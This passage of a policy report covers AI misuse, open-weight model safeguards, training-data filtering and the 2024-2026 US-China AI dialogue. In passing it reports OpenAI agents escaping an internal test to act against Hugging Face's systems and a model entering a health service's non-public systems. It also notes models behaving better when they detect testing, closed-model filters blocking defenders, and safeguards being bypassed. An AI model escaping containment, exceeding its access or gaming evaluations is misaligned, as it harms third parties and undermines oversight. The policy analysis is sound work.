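Distillation matters for misuse because it can transfer abilities from a model with strong safeguards to one without them. The original developer can filter every request to its own model but cannot control the copy. But distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. One plausible reason is that American developers' filters block most answers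 containing attack code, which leaves other developers little of it to copy. If so, the filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones.

Closed-model developers can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but they will find it hard to detect a company that spreads its questions over thousands of accounts or buys access from resellers. Even stopping distillation completely would only lengthen Chinese developers' lag, since they have capable researchers of their own. It would also protect American companies' sales whether or not it stopped any criminals, so China has little reason to treat distillation as a shared safety problem.

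### The case for openness

The US government favors open models too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it said they have "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. The voluntary system for testing frontier models before release doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

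Open models have practical advantages. AISI notes that a hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to its needs and rely on it not to change. No one can take the model away either, which mattered to the companies that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

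Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made the security case for open models to the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped from an internal test and carried out about 17,600 actions against his company's systems. Nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse, but the company had to respond as it would to a criminal attack. Delangue said that when his staff turned to closed models for help, the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell defenders from attackers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* that the staff used a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead.

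Delangue told the Council that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI." He meant both attackers having better AI than defenders and a few companies and countries being ahead of all the others. His argument is strong for a government whose organizations were not among Anthropic's chosen partners, because a free model, even one several months old, may be the best defensive tool its hospitals and ministries can get.

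His company makes its money from open models, but the incident does show a drawback of filters that don't take into account who sent a request. Investigators of an attack have to ask about attack code. Developers can reduce the problem by vetting security professionals and giving them looser filters, as Anthropic has done since October, though a company that applies in the middle of an attack may get approval too late.

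The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't rebuild its network in the week a ransomware gang might need to change its methods. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence against his view, because the company has unusually skilled staff who could start using a new model during an emergency.

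The case also supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it was several months behind the frontier. That is a reason to let defenders have open models of that strength, but it doesn't show that they need open versions of the strongest models as soon as those exist.

### Partial remedies

A developer can delay the release of the weights and let defenders use the model first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Selected security partners tested it, and Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai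 Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

According to Cornelißen, Z.ai also acknowledged in the document it published with the model that hacking ability had grown faster than expected. By the company's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Fable 5 at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8 on a standard test) but clearly worse at exploiting them.

However, many organizations take more than two weeks to install a single update. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service. The downloaded model keeps the training, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed it easily. A delay of several months would help defenders more, but it would hurt a company that competes on having the best open model. If Moonshot released a similar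 model in the meantime, Z.ai would lose customers and attackers would have the capability anyway.

A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where someone who removes the refusals can still get it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested the alternative by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

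The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering is therefore the best protection so far for a model that anyone can alter, at least against people with modest resources.

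The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information it is given. A filtered model lacks expert knowledge of the subject, but it can read and explain the relevant scientific papers if an attacker supplies them or connects it to a search engine. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

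Filtering is also likely to suit biology better than hacking. A model can be excellent at most tasks without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, and few customers would notice the gap. But finding flaws in programs takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing them, which many customers pay for, so removing that knowledge would make the product worse.

Developers have to filter training data before the main training, so filtering does nothing for models that people have already downloaded. Each developer can also filter only its own data. If six Chinese developers removed the biological material and a seventh published an equally capable model without doing so, attackers would use the seventh. Some experts therefore want common guidelines for developers in both countries.

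## The US-China AI dialogue, 2024-2026

Common guidelines for American and Chinese developers would need the support of both governments. Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in 2024. In May 2026 the American side announced a plan to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but by November the two governments were mostly discussing other AI problems. The governments often describe the same meeting differently, so the table separates what both announced from what only one announced.

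| Meeting | Both governments | Only one government |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI took place | US: concern about misuse, including by China. China: objections to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between the governments | US: a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting powerful models |
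| New York, September 20, 2026 | Talks on AI | US: a proposed alert system for national security threats |
| Washington, September 25, 2026 | A dialogue, another round in November and an incident channel | US: the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | A wish to cooperate on AI | US: humans involved in military decisions. China: AI always under human control |

### Geneva and Lima

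Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation to Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation included officials from technology ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, was an expert on relations with the United States who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterward, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side announced an agreement.

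Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from aisafetychina, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The agreement is still the only limit on AI use that both governments have confirmed in these talks. It includes no means of checking compliance and has little to do with misuse by non-state actors, since none of them has a nuclear weapon.

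### Bessent's protocol

The governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, American officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use such a model against the financial system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

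A protocol on best practices could be modest, with American and Chinese developers comparing, for example, how they filter requests and spot suspicious accounts. But Bessent also described the talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors," according to aisafetychina. Taken literally, that would require Chinese developers to stop publishing the weights of their best models. His public remarks did not make clear whether he meant this or the more modest kind of protocol.

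The Chinese government confirmed much less. On May 19 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The United States had announced that the talks would produce a protocol, but nothing public shows that China had accepted it.

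Bessent also made a protocol harder for China to accept. He said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, and he promised to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then take them to the rest of the world. A Chinese official who signed it would seem to be adopting American rules from a position of weakness.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. Reuters has reported that the two governments held talks in July, at which Chinese officials defended distillation, but neither announced progress on the protocol that summer.

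### New York and Washington

The two countries took up AI again in September as part of trade negotiations. On September 20 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that economic officials from both countries discussed a channel for AI concerns. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description is consistent with the earlier talks in Geneva and in July, which took place outside that mechanism or without public notice.

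At the New York talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Five days later in Washington, the leaders agreed to vaguer terms, which Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with another exchange by November, and agreed on a channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident, and the public version of the agreement omitted the national security threshold in the American proposal.

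China's version matched on these points. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a channel for "AI-related incidents." But the governments used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence." Xinhua's report on Shenzhen two months later used "super intelligence" only when summarizing Trump.

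The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not said who will staff it, what they must report or what should happen after a warning. In mid-November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing.

They also have not said whether the channel covers misuse. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. That would probably count as an incident involving an American model, although no user meant any harm. It is less clear whether China would have to warn the United States if it learned that a gang was using a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals. The model would be working as its user intended, and its developer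 might not know about the attack.

### How the aim changed

Soon after the Washington summit, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the commentary account 玉渊谭天, set out a possible agenda for the November dialogue. The account belongs to China's state broadcaster, so the article gives some idea of official thinking without committing the government. It suggested that the two sides first agree on categories and levels of AI risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if a side failed to report. It also suggested placing AI within broader exchanges and giving more countries a voice. Its examples of incidents were models that escape or go out of control, and it did not mention criminals or terrorists.

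Bessent's agenda had also changed. In a speech on November 10, he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also repeated the plan for incident alerts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the speech, does not mention non-state actors, the stated reason for the talks in May.

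This agenda could still help prevent misuse by non-state actors. A test of how well a model writes attack code is useful whether the threat is a gang or an army. But a test reduces misuse only if someone acts on a bad result, for instance by withholding the model's weights, and Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices.

The talks in Shenzhen on November 19 moved further from misuse. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments confirmed this, it would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all military force. But Bessent once described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. A drone that chose its own target in a small strike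 would violate the first version but possibly not the second. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Chinese report of the meeting doesn't confirm the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. For now, the only source for the agreement is one American official, whereas both governments announced the Lima statement.

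After Shenzhen, Bessent did bring up misuse, but as a reason to compete, saying that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In May he had presented a joint protocol as the way to keep powerful models from criminals. By November criminals were using Chinese models to break into networks around the world, and he was treating the problem as one that China had caused and America would handle alone.

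The two countries cooperate against crime in areas other than AI. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work on drugs and on telephone and online fraud had produced good results. After the September summit, both governments reported recent arrests in fentanyl cases, and the White House welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make the drug, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Because online fraudsters increasingly use AI, this police cooperation may already do more to limit misuse than the AI dialogue does, and it doesn't require either side to discuss its models.

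### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unconfirmed whether the round due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November 24 commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A caption with the article still listed the next round as due in November.

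Officials may have held the round without publicity, postponed it, or counted the Shenzhen discussion as the round. The last possibility has some support, because Bessent had said in his speech that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government's account of Shenzhen includes a definition of an incident, a shared test or a list of risks, the specifics that the Chinese side had reportedly left for November.

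Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reports on that meeting mostly concern trade, including planned tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. The two leaders could still use the meeting to announce the terms of the incident channel. The summit is unlikely to produce broader rules on AI, because the United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

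### What the talks should be for

Experts who want the dialogue to continue disagree about how much it should require of either country. MacCarthy and Schonander, who warned in a Brookings essay that China would resist pressure over open models, want the two sides to exchange best practices without negotiating, which would require no signed agreement or inspections. For instance, Z.ai could explain how its security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the company released the weights, and Anthropic could describe what its partners needed most in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. But careful developers would gain most from such an exchange, and attackers can still use the least careful developer's models.

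Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favors parallel action, in which each government restrains its own developers. Parallel rules can stay in force when the governments quarrel, because they don't depend on a joint institution. They suit open-weight models especially well, because American testers can download a Chinese model and check whether its safeguards work, as the Commerce Department's testing center has done. China can't inspect the weights of Claude or GPT, so it would have to take more on trust. Each government might also delay its own rules until the other had acted.

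Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, puts red lines and crisis management at the center of the dialogue. The incident channel is a start on crisis management, and both countries have an interest in not mistaking a criminal attack for a military one. A red line that reduces misuse by non-state actors would be harder to agree on. A promise not to attack each other's power grids with AI would restrain the two governments but not a ransomware gang. The red line would have to bar developers from releasing certain models, such as one that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

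Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the talks to cover constraints on AI capabilities. Such constraints would require the most from both governments, but would also do the most to reduce misuse if they restricted which models people could download. Neither government has shown much interest in an agreement that would limit what its own companies can build or publish, because the United States wants to keep its lead and China wants to keep spreading its open models.

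Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai published her conditions for dialogue on May 14, the same day that Bessent spoke of "U.S. best practices." According to aisafetychina's summary, she wants the countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, and says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US." She is open to discussing misuse, and lists cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud among the suitable topics. But she warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, and she wants developing countries to take part.

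Other Chinese experts were even closer to Bessent's original aim. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors one of the most pressing risks. She considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on how to test models. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed terrorist misuse as a subject for cooperation. These experts don't speak for their government, but their comments suggest that China objected less to the aim than to American control over the remedy.

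*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a different reason some Americans support the talks. Former officials told Chow that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade skeptics in Washington, but it also gives China a reason to bring fewer experts and reveal less.

The two governments have so far chosen the least demanding options, and nothing they have jointly announced restricts AI developers. Their dialogue is for exchanging views, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, and the incident channel adds some of the crisis management that Triolo wants.

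### Who can test and who can decide

One explanation for the dialogue's limited results is the "expertise-authority gap." In both governments, the people who can test models lack the authority to decide what to do about them.

On the American side, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can evaluate models but cannot commit the United States to anything. Bessent can make commitments, or at least ask the president to, but his department, the Treasury, does not evaluate frontier models. He leads the talks because he already handles trade with China, and the Treasury also has a practical interest in AI security. In May it was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair the kind of flaws that Mythos had exposed.

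China also separates technical testing from diplomacy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory can measure whether a model helps with hacking or biology, while He Lifeng and officials from the commerce and foreign ministries speak for the government. Talks between the Shanghai laboratory and CAISI, however productive, would not bind either government.

The gap matters most when the two sides have to turn a general promise into a rule. To warn each other about models with dangerous hacking abilities, for example, they would need to agree on which test results call for a warning. In the joint American and British tests, Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The testers can judge what that means for a real bank. Bessent and He can promise a warning when a model reaches some score, but without the testers they can't tell whether one success in ten is an emergency or an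 ordinary result. If the experts and the officials meet separately, the experts could recommend a threshold that nobody has promised to use, or the officials could promise warnings without setting a threshold, as appears to have happened in the September agreement.

The NSA has both expertise and authority, since it helps develop the classified hacking test and sets its threshold, but an intelligence agency could hardly show China that test. Bessent could also bring CAISI's staff to the next meeting, as arms treaty negotiators have long brought scientists.

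At the Geneva talks, the United States sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, and the talks produced no agreement of their own. In September 2026, economic officials with direct access to their leaders prepared a dialogue and a channel within a week, but without definitions. Two meetings can't prove much, and relations between the countries also differed from one to the other. They do suggest that authority is enough to get an announcement, but that working out the details takes both authority and technical expertise.

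A simpler explanation for the missing details is lack of time. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that the September schedule was very tight and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. If they publish definitions soon, the omission will look less important.

### Mistrust, chips and Trump's objections

Mistrust gives officials a reason not to send their best experts, because a detailed discussion of how to test a model can reveal what their own models can do and how to draw out a dangerous ability. Twelve days before the New York talks, American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Kyle Chan, who contributed to the Brookings essays on non-state actors, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but that distrust could hold back even this.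 Mistrust cannot be the whole explanation, though, because at the same summit the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, where mistrust must be at least as great.

American limits on chip exports have also strained the talks. China complained about the restrictions in Geneva, and disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But progress in the talks hasn't closely followed changes in the controls. In May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second-best chip, yet the two sides made no progress on the protocol. Three days before Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened access again, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, and Xi still asked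 for closer coordination on AI risks. China might have offered more without the new restrictions, but nothing public shows that it would have.

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." This objection doesn't explain why the incident channel lacks definitions, because a warning line between two capitals isn't global governance. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance bears directly on Bessent's protocol, which was supposed to consist of guardrails.

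The gap between expertise and authority and the tight schedule therefore best explain why nobody has defined an incident. Governments could fix both by giving people with the necessary expertise and authority enough time together. The protocol against non-state actors probably stalled for political reasons. Trump was reluctant to add restrictions, and China has strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to refuse the restriction that would matter most to attackers, on the release of powerful open-weight models. Better technical staff could make the protocol clearer but could not remove either objection.

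## Three proposals for cooperation: common safeguards, shared threat information and a hotline

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to keep talking about AI and to open an incident channel, but they have not said what either country should do about misuse. In his essay for the Track II dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University, Chan proposes that the two countries adopt common safeguards for AI models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up a hotline for emergencies. He gives each idea only a paragraph and does not explain what each side would learn about the other or how either could tell whether the other was cheating.

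*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other, without enforcement or verification. None of the proposals would be arms control. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told a Brookings audience in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Even a voluntary measure won't last long if each government suspects the other of ignoring it.

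### Common safeguards

To prevent safety arbitrage, Chan proposes shared limits on the help that models give with cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Officials would agree on the limits, developers would build models that stay within them, and technical bodies such as CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would test the results. The limits would have to bind every developer with a capable model.

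Some kinds of joint work would reveal much more than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that working together might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They consider written rules and research on verification easier to cooperate on than joint testing or shared computing facilities, because a written rule can record what both sides already know.

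They also suggest that rules could specify outcomes instead of methods. A rule might require that a model never give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Anthropic could meet this rule with filters and keep their design secret. Z.ai can't filter requests to a downloaded model, but it could remove the relevant texts from the model's training data.

Sharing a safeguard with an enemy has a precedent. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

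The tests are more sensitive than the rules. A good biology test contains the questions an expert would ask while making a weapon, so sharing it would show a rival what a government's scientists know. Testers also learn how to get the best performance from a model, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could use these techniques to improve its own models. Each country could therefore write its own questions, keep them secret and use them to test the other's public models. Secrecy would also stop developers from training their models to answer those particular questions. But if CAISI announced that a Chinese model had failed a secret test, China could not check the result, so the two sides might need a second set of less sensitive questions that both can see.

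Limits on AI help with hacking would be the hardest to agree on. Both governments use hackers to spy, and a model needs much of the same knowledge for ordinary programming as for an attack. Both countries have renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so they have less reason to want models that help with these. Qi Haotian suggests starting with parallel limits on models' answers about chemical and biological weapons, and doesn't include hacking in his examples of first steps.

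### Testing the other side's models without trust

Neither country needs the other's permission to test an open-weight model, and CAISI has already tested several Chinese ones. American closed models are harder for Chinese testers to examine because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in mainland China, and a tester who asks hundreds of questions about nerve agents looks like an attacker.

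The developers could give Chinese testers special accounts and promise not to close them. But a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers can give those accounts stricter filters, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. To prevent this, testers would need some accounts that the developer can't recognize. American officials, who accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, might struggle to tell testers using those accounts from companies distilling the models.

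A limit on the number of questions would help prevent testers from copying the model. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help and all of them fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, which is a lot of suspicious questions for one account but far too few to copy a frontier model's abilities.

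A passing result covers only the techniques the testers tried. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Matt Sheehan named this problem at the Brookings event as a good subject for technical exchanges.

Testing a company's public models gives no information about its unreleased models or the versions it builds for its government. This gap matters more for rivalry between states than for misuse by non-state actors, who can't use an unreleased model without stealing it or getting help from an insider.

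Timing is a bigger problem for misuse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that fails a test after its release. An agreement on open models would therefore have to rely on the developer's own tests before release. The other country could repeat those tests afterward to check whether the developer had reported the results honestly, but the only penalty for lying would be that nobody believed the developer next time.

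Inspecting unreleased models would require methods that barely exist. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on ways to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model, or whether it trained the model on a particular set of data. Checks on training data could in principle let a developer prove that it had left out dangerous biology data, though someone would still have to examine the data. Inspectors in a data center might also learn about its chips and security. If the two countries built the checking software together, one of them might insert a hidden flaw that kept its own violations from being detected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing such software and paying outsiders to find flaws.

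The Open Skies Treaty has been proposed as a model for limiting what inspectors see. It let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. For AI, the equivalent might be a test that reports only whether a model passed. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, so a similar agreement on AI might not last either.

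### Shared information about attackers

Suppose Anthropic bans a gang for using Claude to hack hospitals, and the gang moves to the Chinese company Moonshot's service. If Moonshot knew how the gang worked, it could look for the same behavior. Chan proposes that the United States and China share what the attackers did, examples of their requests and the AI's answers, what they probably wanted and who they might be. Anthropic would warn an American agency, which would pass the warning to a Chinese agency, and that agency would tell Moonshot or the police.

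Companies hold most of this information, so governments can't run such a system alone. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, similarly argues that the planned alert system lacks a role for the private sector (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If the gang ran a downloaded model, only a company that rented computers to it might notice.

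The items on Chan's list differ in how much they would give away.

| Information | Use to the other country | What it gives away | When to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and programs used in an attack | Block the same attackers | Little | At once |
| Patterns of suspicious use | Find similar accounts | What the developer's monitoring looks for | In general terms |
| Requests that got past a filter | Repair the same gap | A working jailbreak | After the repair |
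| Names of suspects | Investigate or arrest them | Possibly an informant or a wiretap | Case by case |

Chan later suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about particular incidents, some of it already public. The FBI's published alert about Artex would be a good first subject. Chinese companies could check whether attackers had used their computers in the same campaign, and the FBI would not have to reveal anything new.

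Cheating would be hard to detect, because neither government can see the warnings the other decides not to send. A Chinese agency might keep quiet about hackers who work for the state during the day and steal for themselves at night. The Americans might keep quiet about a group they were watching for intelligence. The two sides could at least record every request, how long the answer took and whether it helped. This would show whether the other side was making an effort, though it could still be withholding what it knew.

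### Who counts as a terrorist

The two governments also disagree about which groups and people to look for. China lists the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, as a terrorist organization. The United States dropped it from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying that for more than a decade there had been no credible evidence that the group still existed. China also accused Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, of terrorism, and for years Interpol had a notice out asking police around the world to find him. Interpol deleted the notice in 2018.

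Shared information about AI accounts could cause the same trouble. Chinese officials might report that an account had used Claude to write terrorist propaganda and ask who owned it. The owner could be a gang member or an exile writing about prison camps. If Americans name a suspect to the Chinese police, that person may not get a fair trial. Chinese officials may also suspect that an American request about a hacker is an attempt to expose an intelligence operation.

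Sharing descriptions of conduct, without the word "terrorist," would be safer. The two governments could limit the exchange to a short list of acts that are crimes in both countries, such as breaking into a hospital's network or trying to make a nerve agent. For the same reason, extradition treaties commonly require that the act be a crime in both countries. The governments could also exclude anything that a person has only said or written, and leave out names at first. A government could still falsely accuse a dissident of hacking, so officials would have to examine each request for a name and sometimes refuse it.

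### The 2015 agreement on cybercrime

The United States and China have tried something similar before. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, regular meetings of senior officials to review the speed and quality of those answers, and a hotline for problems with the requests. Chinese police had reportedly arrested several hackers at American request shortly before the summit.

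The security company FireEye later found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had started about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise on trade secrets, and the regular meetings had lapsed.

A government's answer to questions about an attack may settle little, as happened after hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. American officials suspected the Chinese state. After the first meeting under the agreement, in December 2015, China's state news agency reported that an investigation had found that criminals were responsible. That may have been true, but outsiders could not check it, and a government that had ordered the theft would have had reason to give the same answer.

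The 2015 agreement produced procedures and some cooperation within months, so cooperation on this subject is possible. But the agreement was weak because it depended on officials who wanted it to work. An exchange about AI misuse would be more likely to survive a year of poor relations if ordinary police and technical staff ran it and neither president had to approve each step.

### What could a rival be told about broken encryption?

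A discovery made public in December 2026 shows the limits of sharing threat information. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods.

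Three American agencies had given a first public warning on December 2. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the American standards for post-quantum cryptography don't share the weaknesses.

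*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. There is no public sign that China received a private warning.

Chan's proposal concerns people who misuse AI, so it does not cover a flaw in mathematics. But the case is a good test of the proposal, because the same facts would help a country protect its own banks and read another country's messages. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's NCSC, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If he is right, foreign intelligence agencies are most likely to use the details, so a rival government would be the worst recipient.

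Remedies for threats are the safest thing for states to share. For example, the advice to move to post-quantum cryptography is public, and China can follow it using the American standards or its own. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries have long cooperated on cryptographic standards through international bodies while keeping their own systems secure.

Naming the affected systems would be riskier because it would tell researchers where to look. Even a yes-or-no answer could give this away. Many Chinese banks and government offices use SM2, a Chinese standard based on elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics that Western systems use too. If a Chinese official asked whether SM2 was affected, "yes" would point researchers to elliptic curves and "no" would give them less reason to look there. American officials would have to refuse every question of this kind, including those with a harmless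 answer.

The method itself should stay secret for much longer. The details of an ordinary software flaw do little harm once the company has repaired it and customers have installed the update, but replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by mid-2027, while Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they learn the method, so publishing it would expose old secrets even after everyone had switched to new cryptography.

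The United States would have lost little by giving China a few days' notice of the announcement. Segal (2026) observes in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that many people took the warnings to mean that current encryption was already unsafe, and the price of bitcoin fell. American officials could have told Chinese regulators in a short private message that a public warning was coming, that they saw no immediate threat and that nobody had attacked anything. They could also have included a cryptographic hash of the full description, as Anthropic did with the software flaws that Mythos found, so that China could later confirm that the warning had been honest.

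The United States could hardly expect more in return. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning of them. A Chinese laboratory that made such a discovery would therefore probably also tell Beijing first.

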